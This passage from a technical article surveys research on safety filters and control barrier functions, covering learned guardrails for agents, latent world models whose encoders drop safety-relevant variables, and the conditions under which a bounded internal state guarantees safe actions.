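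Pandya and colleagues then attached the guardrail to three other language models that did the driving. For comparison, they trained a monitor on labels that recorded whether the next step would cause a failure, and had it stop the car when it raised an alarm. This monitor had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, but the cars reached the goal no more often than with no guardrail. Giving the monitor a good recovery policy barely helped, because by the time it raised an alarm, often no steering could save the car.

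In a simulated web shop, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. In one example from Pandya and colleagues, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded Llama model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The third removal made the task impossible, because removing the two most expensive remaining items would still have left $50.99. The unguarded model's final total was $118.98, and the guardrail's was $40.94. Over eight starting carts, the guardrail succeeded seven times and the unguarded Llama models four or five times. GPT-4o also succeeded seven times, without special training.

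In the last experiment, the guardrail could only give advice, and another language model played the human driver. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering action, so the experiment tested whether the guardrail could persuade the driver to take it. When the guardrail gave advice only in danger, the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, it fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent.

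In all three experiments, the safe set is defined exactly, but the score and the fallback are learned approximations. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee. They suggest that statistical tests could bound a guardrail's error after training.

The equations also depart from the definition in two ways. The factor γ, which makes the training converge, gives distant failures less weight. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure with a margin of −0.1, the score is positive when the failure is about ten or more steps away. The underlying equation also averages over random outcomes, so an action that leads equally often to values of +3 and −1 scores +1 and passes, although it leads to failure half the time.

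### Too wide and too narrow

If the admissible region is too wide, a system can cause harm without leaving it, even though every guarantee about the region holds. Marín and Chaudhary describe an attacker who attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 that would require a second approval. The drift measure reaches about 0.002, against a threshold of 0.085, so the agent's state stays well inside the region. RiskGate blocks the fifth transfer only because a separate rule detects such sequences. *Safe-SDL* reports that real incidents in automated laboratories, including overheated reactions and robot collisions, typically result from gaps in the specified region, missing sensors or poor checks on AI-written procedures.

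A region that is too narrow blocks useful work. Heim and colleagues observe that engineers often set safety limits stricter than necessary because the quantity they can measure is only an indirect sign of failure. For example, a planetary rover might avoid all steep ground, though it could cross some of it. This is a particular problem in a research laboratory, which exists to explore new conditions, because fixed limits keep the AI system within those already characterised. *Safe-SDL* proposes measuring both the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags and the share of the intended work that fits inside the region.

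The effect of a narrow region on performance depends on what the controller would have done without it. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) had a program learn which actions to allow a simulated hovering craft. After 196 samples and four crashes, the allowed set was 43 percent too small. Even so, the resulting control inputs differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2 percent of the input range, because the controller would never have chosen most of the missing actions.

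For the same reason, such a region is risky to reuse with another controller. It only has to exclude the unsafe actions that this controller would prefer to the best safe one, so it may still contain other unsafe actions. If a company replaced the language model behind an agent, a region learned for the old model might not stop the new one from choosing an unsafe action.

Narrowing a region can also leave it without any invariant part. In the example with dx/dt = x/5 + u, one party might insist on x ≤ 10 and another on x ≥ 6. A controller can keep x ≤ 10 forever from any state up to 5, and x ≥ 6 forever from any state above 6. But the region that meets both requirements, from 6 to 10, has an empty kernel, because x rises past 10 from every state in it, whatever the controller does.

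### Who draws the boundary

People have to choose the region. *Safe-SDL* divides the responsibility: scientists are responsible for the aims of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers define the limits, and equipment vendors and system integrators ensure that the hardware stays within them. Limits are easiest to define when a rule already contains a number, such as a cap on stored chemicals. But an instruction to "maintain sterile technique" covers cleaning surfaces, managing airflow and handling tools, and someone has to decide what each of these requires of a robot.

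People may also disagree about what the limit should measure, and a proof of invariance cannot show which measure is right. RiskGate's fairness limit allows the rejection rates of two groups to differ by up to 25 percentage points. US regulators use a four-fifths rule, under which one group's approval rate should be at least 80 percent of another's. In Marín and Chaudhary's loan example, the majority's approval rate is 88 percent, so the minority's must be at least 70.4 percent to satisfy that rule. Without intervention, the minority's rate would fall below this level at about application 338 but would not reach RiskGate's limit until application 481. For more than 140 applications, the agent would be inside its admissible region while violating the four-fifths rule.

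Changing the boundary later can take a lot of time. An engineer can edit a temperature limit in seconds but may then have to redo the proof. Pandya and colleagues built the definition of failure into their guardrail through training, which took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping on a single graphics processor. They leave to future work a guardrail that could accept different users' definitions while it runs.

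## When the chosen variables leave out something safety depends on

The safety condition for a robot that works from camera images usually applies to a latent state z = E(x). Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that uses such a condition to keep a robot from spilling the contents of a bag.

A *fiber* is the set of all world states x that share a given z. If an encoder keeps a car's position but drops its speed, a car parked ten metres from a wall and a car passing the same spot at 100 km/h are in the same fiber. A barrier on z has the same value for both, so a proof that z stays in its region doesn't show whether the car is parked or moving.

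### When a latent guarantee carries over

The barrier φ(z) is a function of the latent state z, and h(x) is the true safety of the world state x, which is negative when x is unsafe. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a guarantee about φ implies one about h.

Under the first condition, the *induced latent safe set* contains a latent state z only if every world state in its fiber is safe. A single unsafe state therefore excludes the whole fiber, including any safe states in it. If the barrier's region lies inside the induced latent safe set, the world state is safe whenever the latent state is in the region.

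The second condition concerns the latent model's error in predicting how z moves. The *conjugacy error* γ is the largest difference, over all world states, between the true rate of change of z and the rate the latent model predicts. If φ changes by at most L per unit of z, this error can lower dφ/dt by at most Lγ. As with any model error, the state may then overshoot, in this case as far as φ = −Lγ/α for a barrier condition with rate α. The enlarged region, φ ≥ −Lγ/α, must still fit inside the induced safe set.

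Lutkus and colleagues apply this to two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each vehicle. The encoder keeps three of these dimensions, two for the position of one vehicle relative to the other and one for the controlled vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance can change that vehicle's velocity by up to 1, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforces a minimum distance of 5. In simulation, a disturbance that always pushed the vehicles together never brought them closer than 4.5.

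The encoder in this example keeps everything that matters because a person chose it to preserve the relative position, which determines the distance. Lutkus and colleagues also trained an encoder for a cart that balances a pole, with stability as the goal. They checked the conditions for that system only on grids and sampled trajectories, which they note is not a rigorous proof. They leave control from camera images to future work.

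### A failure that no monitor can detect

Mootz and colleagues show what can happen when the first condition fails. Their system has two variables:

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂

The encoder keeps only the first, so z = x₁. True safety depends on both:

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂

Consider two runs with a = −1, ℓ = 0.5 and no control input, both starting at x₁ = 0. In the first, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, and h stays at 1. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1eᵗ, so h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ, which becomes negative after about 3 units of time and keeps falling without limit. Both z and u stay at 0 in both runs.

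The latent model dz/dt = u is exact here, so the conjugacy error is zero. The barrier φ = 1 − z satisfies its condition and equals 1 in both runs. Every fiber contains states with a large x₂, so the induced latent safe set is empty and no region fits inside it. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues.

No other function of z would do better. To certify safety, φ(z) must never exceed the true safety h of any reachable state with that z. But φ(0) is fixed, and h decreases without bound in the second run, so it eventually drops below φ(0).

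Monitoring z and u while the system runs doesn't help either, because any calculation based on their history gives the same result in both runs, although only one is safe. This rules out anomaly detectors, larger classifiers and comparisons of predicted with observed latent states. The designer would need another sensor or a different encoder.

The argument holds only if x₂ has no influence on z, grows by itself, and reduces safety without limit. If x₂ had a small influence on z, so that dx₁/dt = u + cx₂, a monitor could recover it as x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c, though with c = 0.01 an error of 0.1 in the measured value of dz/dt would become an error of 10 in x₂. If x₂ instead entered h as tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1, it would still grow, but its effect on safety would be limited. The designer could then allow for the worst case by using φ = 1 − z − ℓ, which would never overstate safety, and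 a controller could keep the system safe by holding z at or below 1 − ℓ.

### How much safety can vary within a fiber

Mootz and colleagues measure that worst case with the *fiber defect*. For each z, they choose a reference state in its fiber. The defect D(z) is the largest drop in true safety from the reference state to any reachable state in that fiber.

Suppose that φ satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model and never overstates safety at the reference states. Wherever the world state is in its fiber, its safety is at most D(z) below the reference, so

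h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

Since φ can fall to −Lγ/α, true safety never drops below −(Lγ/α + D), where D is now the largest defect of any reachable fiber. This bound is negative, so the theorem doesn't yet guarantee safety. The designer has to subtract both margins, Lγ/α and D, from the barrier and then check that the barrier condition still holds at the boundary of the smaller safe set.

For an example with a finite defect, Mootz and colleagues let the hidden variable decay. They set b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, keep z at 0.5 with no control input, and let x₂ start anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. Over time x₂ tends to 0.5/a. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, the defect is half the largest value that x₂ reaches:

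| Decay rate a | Largest x₂ | Barrier reading | Fiber defect | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or below | no limit | 0.5 | infinite | no limit |

The barrier value is 0.5 in every row. At a = 0.8, safety is guaranteed to be at least 0.1, so the system is safe. Worst-case safety crosses zero at a = 0.5 without any change in the latent state.

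The exact defect is easy to calculate in this example, but usually it isn't. Mootz and colleagues also give a general bound for hidden variables that decay at rate a. Such a variable never exceeds its largest starting value plus κ/a, where κ is the strongest push it gets from the visible variables. At a = 0.8 this gives 0.8 + 0.5/0.8 = 1.425. The fiber is at most twice that wide, and safety changes by 0.5 per unit along it, so the defect is at most 1.425, though its true value is 0.4. A designer who knew only the bound would have to subtract 1.425 from a reading of 0.5 and could not certify the state.

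### Which omissions are fatal

For linear systems, there is a test of whether the defect is finite. Control theorists call a system *detectable* if the state decays to zero by itself along every direction that never affects the measurements. Mootz and colleagues require this decay only along directions that affect safety, so an encoder may drop a growing variable as long as h doesn't depend on it.

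If a system passes the test, the defect is finite and every properly calibrated latent barrier transfers with some margin. If it fails, no continuous barrier on z can certify safety, even if the controller has a memory of past latent states. Both conclusions assume that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that each hidden direction grows or decays exponentially. The second also requires a range of starting states wide enough to include the hidden direction. An engineer can run the test before training a controller or a barrier.

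Passing it may still be of little practical use. The system with a = 0.1 passes, but its defect of 2.5 is five times the barrier reading.

Common training methods do not ensure that an encoder keeps the information safety depends on. Many robot world models learn to predict their own next latent state. Mapping everything to one point would make this trivial, so training also favours latent states that are spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can reach the lowest possible training loss while dropping every unstable direction. In the paper's construction, the stable part of the state evolves independently of the unstable part, so a model that encodes only the stable part can predict it perfectly, and rescaling provides the required spread. No controller that uses only this latent state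 can stabilise the system.

The proposed remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a short sequence. If the reconstruction is exact, a linear encoder must have kept every direction that actions can reach within the sequence. In a test with images of a cart and pole, a simple linear controller on the latent state balanced the pole in none of ten trials without this extra training and in all ten with it. But planners that search over many possible action sequences succeeded in at least nine trials out of ten without the remedy. The original encoder must have kept enough information for these planners, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the total loss that the theorem allows.

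### Encoders for a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues also used a simulated cart and pole, with safety defined by the cart's position. The cart is safe within 2 metres of the centre of its track:

h = 1 − |p|/2

where p is its distance from the centre in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other.

The first encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is or how fast it moves. Two runs started with the pole at the same angle. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre, and in the other, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent histories were identical, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8.

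They then trained 60 small networks to compress the four state variables into two. Half, the plain encoders, learned only to predict their latent state and imitate an expert controller. The other half also had to retain the cart's position well enough for a linear formula to recover it. Both groups imitated the expert equally well.

A guarantee is usable only if the barrier's maximum value exceeds the sum of the two margins. Otherwise, no latent state has a value high enough to certify safety. At a rate of α = 4, the estimated bound was usable for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to retain position, but for none of the 29 plain encoders that qualified for the comparison.

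Choosing encoders by model error alone would have favoured the wrong ones. The plain encoders had a lower average model error than the others (0.96 against 1.29) but a much higher median estimated fiber defect (0.803 against 0.032). Average accuracy also understates the problem. A linear formula recovered the cart's position from the plain encoders with a typical error of 14 centimetres, but in their worst cases a cart near the centre had almost the same latent state as one 1.5 metres away.

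The choice of α also matters because a higher rate reduces the margin needed for model error. Among the encoders that retained position, the bound was usable for 3 at a rate of 1, 19 at a rate of 2, 29 at a rate of 4 and 30 at a rate of 8. It was usable for none of the plain encoders at any of these rates, because α does not affect the defect.

These results concern what one can certify, not how the carts behaved. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track in every test run, including all 29 plain ones without a usable bound. In one run with the remaining plain encoder, which also lacked a guarantee, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26. The positive results aren't proofs, because Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins from samples. They also gave the encoders the true state as input, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have.

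### Hot wax and hidden rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy produced such failures on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025). In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. An ordinary colour camera barely shows temperature. A filter trained on colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera lifted it every time.

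On average, the colour-only filter intervened before the wax overheated, but the fallback policy it switched to usually left the pan where it was. In one recorded sequence, the filter's world model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. The missing temperature had distorted both the model's estimate of the current danger and what it learned about the effects of actions.

Kim and colleagues estimated that a colour image removes about 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, compared with 80 percent for an infrared image. A standard accuracy score would have made the colour camera look adequate, because most frames were safe. A simple classifier on the camera's encoded images judged 87 percent of all frames correctly.

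In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour image clearly shows a spill after it happens, and the same measure came to 96 percent. But the image doesn't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

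For each task, Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs only the colour camera during operation. For the wax, they trained the model to predict infrared images as well as colour ones. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with a real infrared camera. The model had learned that lifting the pan helps but not when it is necessary, because colour images still didn't show how hot the wax was.

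For the rice, the alarm threshold was set from recorded spills and should let through about 12 percent of spills. With a full bottle, both the colour-only filter and the one with the touch sensor let through 14 percent. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring 60 percent of the time and the colour-only filter 18 percent. The bottle's contents, like x₂ in the tanh(x₂) term, are a hidden variable with a limited effect, so enough caution can cover it, but less useful work gets done.

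### Allowing for errors in the latent state

Even an encoder that keeps the right variables starts from an imperfect estimate of the world state. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with a box of possible states. It computes a set that contains every latent state the box could produce, then uses the barrier's lowest value over that set.

Their test used a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a rod through a gate 1.2 metres wide. The encoder reduced 16 state variables to 8, and three barriers covered vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The quadrotor passed safely in all five scenarios with the set-based method, in two with a fixed safety margin, and in one with an ordinary evaluation at a single point. The point evaluation reported a barrier as satisfied in 135 of 3,324 checks where the set contained an unsafe value.

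The fixed margin of 0.031 did poorly because the three barriers needed different margins. The average gap between the point and set values was 12 times larger for vertical clearance than for swing, so the fixed margin was too small for vertical clearance and about five times too large for swing.

The transfer theorem gave no guarantee for the quadrotor, because the largest conjugacy error, 2.46, was too large for the allowance in all three barriers. The evidence for the method is its success in five chosen scenarios. The box covers only errors in the estimate. A better sensor would shrink the box but not the fibers, whose size depends on what the encoder discards.

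A filter can instead become more cautious when its predictions start to fail. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. It then bases its action on the least safe latent state within a certain distance of its current prediction. That distance grows with recent errors, up to a fixed maximum. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The errors rose and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle in time, while the earlier filters in the comparison let the car hit it.

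This works because the slippery zone affected the latent state. In the two-variable system of Mootz and colleagues, the prediction error is always zero, so the distance would shrink to zero while the system became unsafe. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the chosen distance, and here it would never exceed it.

### What caution costs

A filter can handle mixed fibers by refusing every action that might be unsafe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions the filter then has to refuse.

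The fiber defect is no use for this when the data are labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", because a single mixed fiber gives it its maximum value. Exact fibers also can't be observed in such data, since two images almost never produce exactly the same numbers. The study therefore groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To reject every unsafe example, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also reject at least this share of the safe ones. The overlap depends on cell size, so it can only be used to compare encoders with cells of the same size.

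In the experiment, a planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze, with a block in a random place. The block was visible to the camera, and the filter could make the ball brake. The study compared three latent states:

- The *planner latent* came from a world model trained without safety labels.
- The *joint latent* came from the same kind of model with safety labels added to its training.
- The *safety latent* came from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

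Each filter had a threshold that should let through about 2 percent of unsafe actions.

| | Planner latent | Joint latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, due to the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

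All three filters met the 2 percent target within sampling error, but the target is an average over every kind of danger. The filter using the planner latent accepted 15.3 percent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, but its average stayed near the target because it accepted very few that led into walls.

The study tested whether each encoder had kept information about the block, using 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. In each pair, the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The planner latent was almost identical for the two scenes, and the filter that used it never made the right decision in both. The filter that used the safety latent was right in both scenes for 86 percent of pairs.

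The planner's world model was also trained as Toso and colleagues propose, with a network that reconstructs actions from latent states. That training favours variables that the actions can change, and the ball's pushes couldn't move the block. An encoder can therefore keep everything needed to steer the ball and still leave out the obstacle.

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all episodes ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. The safety latent reduced these figures to 6 and 1 percent. The other two filters kept wall contacts to at most 1 percent, largely because they stopped the ball so often. The study covers one maze and one world model. It set its thresholds using random actions, so the 2 percent bound may not apply to the actions a planner chooses.

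## Why a bounded state need not give a safe action

A system can do harm even if its encoder loses no information, its controller measures the internal state perfectly, and a correct proof shows that the state never leaves its region. This is because the system's actions depend on more than its internal state, and the effects of those actions depend on its surroundings.

### The condition on actions

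Write the action as

a = π(z, o, ξ)

where z is the internal state, o the current observation, ξ a random draw, and π the rule that turns them into an action. Let R be the region that contains z, and let w be the world state. Two sets of pairs (w, a) matter here:

- A(R) contains every pair that can occur while z is in R, over all possible observations and random draws.
- S contains every pair in which action a does no harm in world state w.

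The bound on the internal state makes the actions safe exactly when

A(R) ⊆ S

The inference fails if any pair in A(R) is outside S. The invariance theorem shows only that z stays in R, so A(R) ⊆ S needs a separate proof.

Suppose a robot's internal state is a speed command s, which a controller keeps between 0 and 1 metre per second. The robot drives at that speed for one second and then computes a new command. If the nearest obstacle is d metres ahead, a command is harmless if s ≤ d. With 10 metres of clearance, every command in the region is harmless. With 0.2 metres, a command of 1 drives the robot into the obstacle after 0.2 seconds. The command is still within its region, but the pair (0.2, 1) is in A(R) and not in S, so the inclusion fails.

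### Why the inference works for a car

The simulated car of Ames and colleagues must keep a safe distance from the car in front. That distance is a state variable, and harm means it becomes too small. The action is the car's acceleration, and the dynamics determine how each acceleration changes the distance. A proof that the state stays in the safe region therefore covers the consequences of every acceleration the controller applies.

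The car's filter permits hard acceleration 150 metres behind the other car but not close behind it, because the barrier inequality contains both the distance and the acceleration. Adding the clearance d to the robot's state would have the same effect. With h = d − s, a filter would limit commands to at most d, so the robot could drive at 1 metre per second in the open but at most 0.2 metres per second when the obstacle is 0.2 metres away.

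Even for the car, the inference covers only harms that the state describes, so the proof doesn't rule out hitting a pedestrian who steps between the two cars.

### A bound that holds whatever the system does

Some internal states stay bounded regardless of how the system behaves. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it with each input. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) proves that if the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and every number in the memory starts in that range, every number stays in it. This is because each number's next value is a weighted average of its current value and another number in the range. The proof works for any trained weights, much as Sharma's clipping bounds arousal whatever the chatbot writes.

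A bound on the network's memory does not by itself make its actions safe. The network's output is a linear function of its memory. If one such network steers a robot away from people, reversing the sign of its output gives a network that steers towards them and has the same bound on its memory.

Keeping an internal state in range often takes some knowledge of the surroundings. An animal that holds its body temperature steady, for example, has to respond to the weather. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that whatever regulates a system well must itself model it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note that the original theorem doesn't establish this. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any agent that regulates successfully, even one that regulates only itself, as having beliefs about its environment. But these beliefs may be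 trivial. The GRU's memory stays in range in every environment, so its bound is compatible with the belief that anything may be happening outside.

### One state, several actions

Many AI systems choose partly at random, so the same state and observation can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent gives each of ten actions a score between −3 and 3 and picks an action with probability proportional to e^score. Each action then has a probability of at least

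e⁻³ / (10 e³) ≈ 0.00025

Over 10,000 decisions, the agent has at least a 92 percent chance of taking any given action at least once, including a harmful one. Here the bound on the scores guarantees that the harmful action stays possible. The designer can delete that action from the list before the draw, but then safety comes from the restriction on actions rather than the bound.

Sometimes the controller can see the random draw before it acts. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) uses this for models that turn random noise into an image or a movement step by step. At each step the program draws the noise and then computes the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition for that draw. Pure noise almost never satisfies the constraint, so the barrier starts with an allowance that shrinks to zero by the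 last step. If every correction satisfies the exact condition, the final sample meets the constraint for every sequence of draws, which a controller that sees only the state generally can't achieve.

*Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) treats a robot's planned path as a function of the task, a latent vector and a random seed. The analysis fixes the seed, so the safety margin of a latent vector applies only to the path produced with that seed.

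### One action, different circumstances

Removing chance doesn't help with the speed command, because whether the command is harmful depends on where it is carried out. Text likewise depends on its context. "Yes, go ahead" is a harmless reply to a question about lunch, but not to one about mixing bleach with ammonia.

This problem remains even when the guarantee applies directly to the action. In one experiment by Gadginmath and colleagues, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target position. The barrier limited the average curvature of the planned path, because jerky motion can damage motors. The planner exceeded the limit 14 times per episode on average without the filter and never in 100 episodes with it, while its average reward stayed at 0.92. A smooth path can still hit an obstacle, and Gadginmath and colleagues note that preventing collisions would require a model of how actions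 change the physical state.

A designer who can't measure the circumstances must assume the worst case. If the clearance may be as small as 0.2 metres, the speed limit must be 0.2 metres per second everywhere, and if the clearance may be zero, the only safe command is to stand still.

### A decoder between state and action

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed image of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers. A decoder then turns this into 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, which is 48 times as many numbers. The controller has no control over the decoder, so keeping the compressed image within bounds doesn't by itself guarantee that the final picture satisfies a constraint.

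Gadginmath and colleagues first tested a model that works directly on pixels. It had to generate a bedroom with a given picture of a window in a 50 × 70 pixel rectangle, and it did. They then tried the same kind of constraint with Stable Diffusion v1.5. For a latent image z and decoder D, the barrier was h(D(z)), so the filter decoded the latent image at each step, compared the result with the window, and corrected z. A distinct patch appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and blended into its surroundings.

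Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which is not invertible and introduces errors. But non-invertibility can't be the whole explanation. If the final latent image had satisfied h(D(z)) ≥ 0, the decoded picture would have met the constraint by definition, even if many other latent images decoded to the same picture. The filter must therefore have failed to enforce its condition. Perhaps no latent image decodes to the window within the tolerance, so no correction could have worked. Or the corrections may have missed because the filter approximates the barrier with a straight line at each step, and a decoder can be strongly curved. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

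They suggest a rough correction in the latent space followed by a final one on the decoded pixels.

### Barriers in latent-space motion planning

A decoder between the state and the action matters more when the output is a movement. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) tested a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a target without touching a cylindrical obstacle. An encoder compressed the joint angles and the position of the arm's tip into seven latent variables. The planner moved through this latent space towards the target, and a decoder turned each step into joint angles.

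The barrier was a neural network B trained on safe and unsafe examples. At each step, B was supposed to lose at most a fraction α of its value. If the planner's next step would have violated this, the program moved the latent state in the direction that raises B fastest. A separate program then checked the decoded plan against the exact geometry of the arm and the obstacle. The table shows results over 500 scenarios per setting.

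| Obstacle | α | No collision | Reached the target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 88.2% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| Fixed | 0.20 | 82.0% | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Fixed | 1 | 58.4% | 99.0% | 58.0% |
| One of four positions | 0.10 | 89.8% | 93.6% | 83.8% |
| Random | 0.05 | 39.8% | 69.4% | 33.0% |

The barrier was more effective than the collision classifier it replaced. With the fixed obstacle, the best of 35 versions of a planner that used the classifier succeeded in 63.6 percent of scenarios. But the barrier did not guarantee safe plans. At α = 0, B may not fall at all, so with a correct barrier and exact corrections, no plan that started safely could have collided, but 11.8 percent did.

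Several errors could have caused these collisions. The barrier was a trained network without a proof, and the corrections used a linear approximation and were capped in size. Ravula and Ramesh add that the decoder is highly nonlinear, so a step that is safe in latent space can occasionally become an unsafe motion. They don't report how many collisions happened while B was non-negative, which would directly test the inclusion.

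The result for random obstacles has a different main cause. The barrier was trained on the steps of a planner that ignored obstacles, and in use it was often applied to states that were already unsafe. Before correction, B averaged −0.28. From a state with that value, the condition at α = 0.05 requires only that the next value be at least −0.266, which is still unsafe. The latent state was often outside its region, so the result is mostly a failure of invariance.

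Zhang and colleagues base the final guarantee on the decoded path rather than the latent state. Their method first steers the latent vector towards paths with a larger safety margin, then decodes it and applies an ordinary barrier filter to the points of the resulting path. The latent stage makes the filtering stage easier. With one typical choice of constants, reducing the path's worst violation from 0.4 to 0.1 halves the violation-dependent part of the time bound and cuts the bound on corrective effort to an eighth.

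They also assume a limit on how fast the decoded path can change with the latent vector. Such a limit can be used to prove the inclusion for a small region. Suppose a path clears every obstacle by 0.3 metres, and changing the latent vector by one unit moves no point of the path by more than 5 metres. Then every latent vector less than 0.06 units from the original decodes to a path whose points remain clear of the obstacles. This holds for one seed and one arrangement of obstacles. Zhang and colleagues' training encourages such a limit but doesn't guarantee it.

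### When a safe output makes the internal state grow

The inference can also fail in the other direction. A filter can keep an output within its limits while the rest of the state grows without bound. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

The requirement is x₁ ≥ 0. A conventional controller brings all three variables to rest at a chosen target for both a = −1 and a = 1. The relative degree is 2, so the filter must also keep a second quantity, 2x₁ + x₂, non-negative.

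With a = −1, the filter barely changes the outcome. With a = 1, x₁ stays non-negative but x₃ grows without limit. Adding the two quantities that the filter keeps non-negative gives 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and so

dx₃/dt ≥ x₃

If x₃ starts at 0.1, it is at least 14.8 after 5 units of time. To bring x₃ down, the controller would have to make x₁ fall faster than the filter allows. In the simulation, the filter intervened even though the original controller kept x₁ non-negative on its own.

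A less restrictive filter would help from some starting states but not from others. The difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. If x₃ starts above x₁, this difference grows at least exponentially for as long as x₁ ≥ 0, whatever the controller does. From such a state, no controller can satisfy the requirement forever and also keep x₃ bounded.

Mootz and colleagues distinguish this from their own example, where the controller cannot measure the variable that grows, and the growth needs no input. Here the controller can measure x₃, and the filter's corrections make it grow. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises related failures, in which a filtered system can get stuck, cycle or grow without bound even though the original controller would bring it to rest from every starting point.

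Choi and colleagues propose a test called a *minimum phase condition*. It concerns the variables that remain besides the barrier function and the derivatives the filter uses, such as x₃ in the example. The filter lets the controller satisfy the barrier inequality by any margin of zero or more. The condition holds if some choice of this margin makes the remaining variables settle. For a linear system with one input, this is possible only if they settle by themselves, which in the example means a < 0.

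Meeting the condition makes a bounded state possible but doesn't ensure it. In a simulation of a cart and pole with drag, a plain filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted away. With a controller designed to settle the cart, the cart still drifted when the filter's rate was 2, but everything stayed bounded at a rate of 10. Choi and colleagues also tried adding a second input that acts directly on x₃, and a filter with an extra stability constraint then kept all three variables bounded even with a = 1. The analysis assumes that inputs have no limits.

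### When the inference is sound

A bound on the internal state alone is enough to guarantee a safe action in a few cases. One is when harm depends only on the bounded variables, as with the distance between two cars. Another is when every action available from the bounded region is harmless in all circumstances, as with a motor too weak to injure anyone. A third is when something else restricts the circumstances, such as a warehouse layout that leaves at least 1 metre of clearance whenever the robot starts a new command.

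In other cases, the proof has to cover the internal state and the surroundings together. Virgo and colleagues define the acceptable states of an agent and its environment as a set of pairs. An agent regulates successfully if some non-empty part of this set is invariant for the combined system. With random choices included, the inference from state to action is sound if there is a set K of pairs (z, w) such that:

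1. The system starts in K.
2. From every pair in K, every action that any possible observation or random draw can produce is harmless.
3. After every such action, and whatever the surroundings do in the meantime, the next pair is also in K.

No harmful action can then occur at any step. The action in condition 2 is the final output, after any decoder. If harmful draws are rare but possible, the guarantee only limits the probability of a harmful action. A limit of 1 in 10,000 at each step allows up to a 10 percent chance of at least one harmful action over 1,000 steps.

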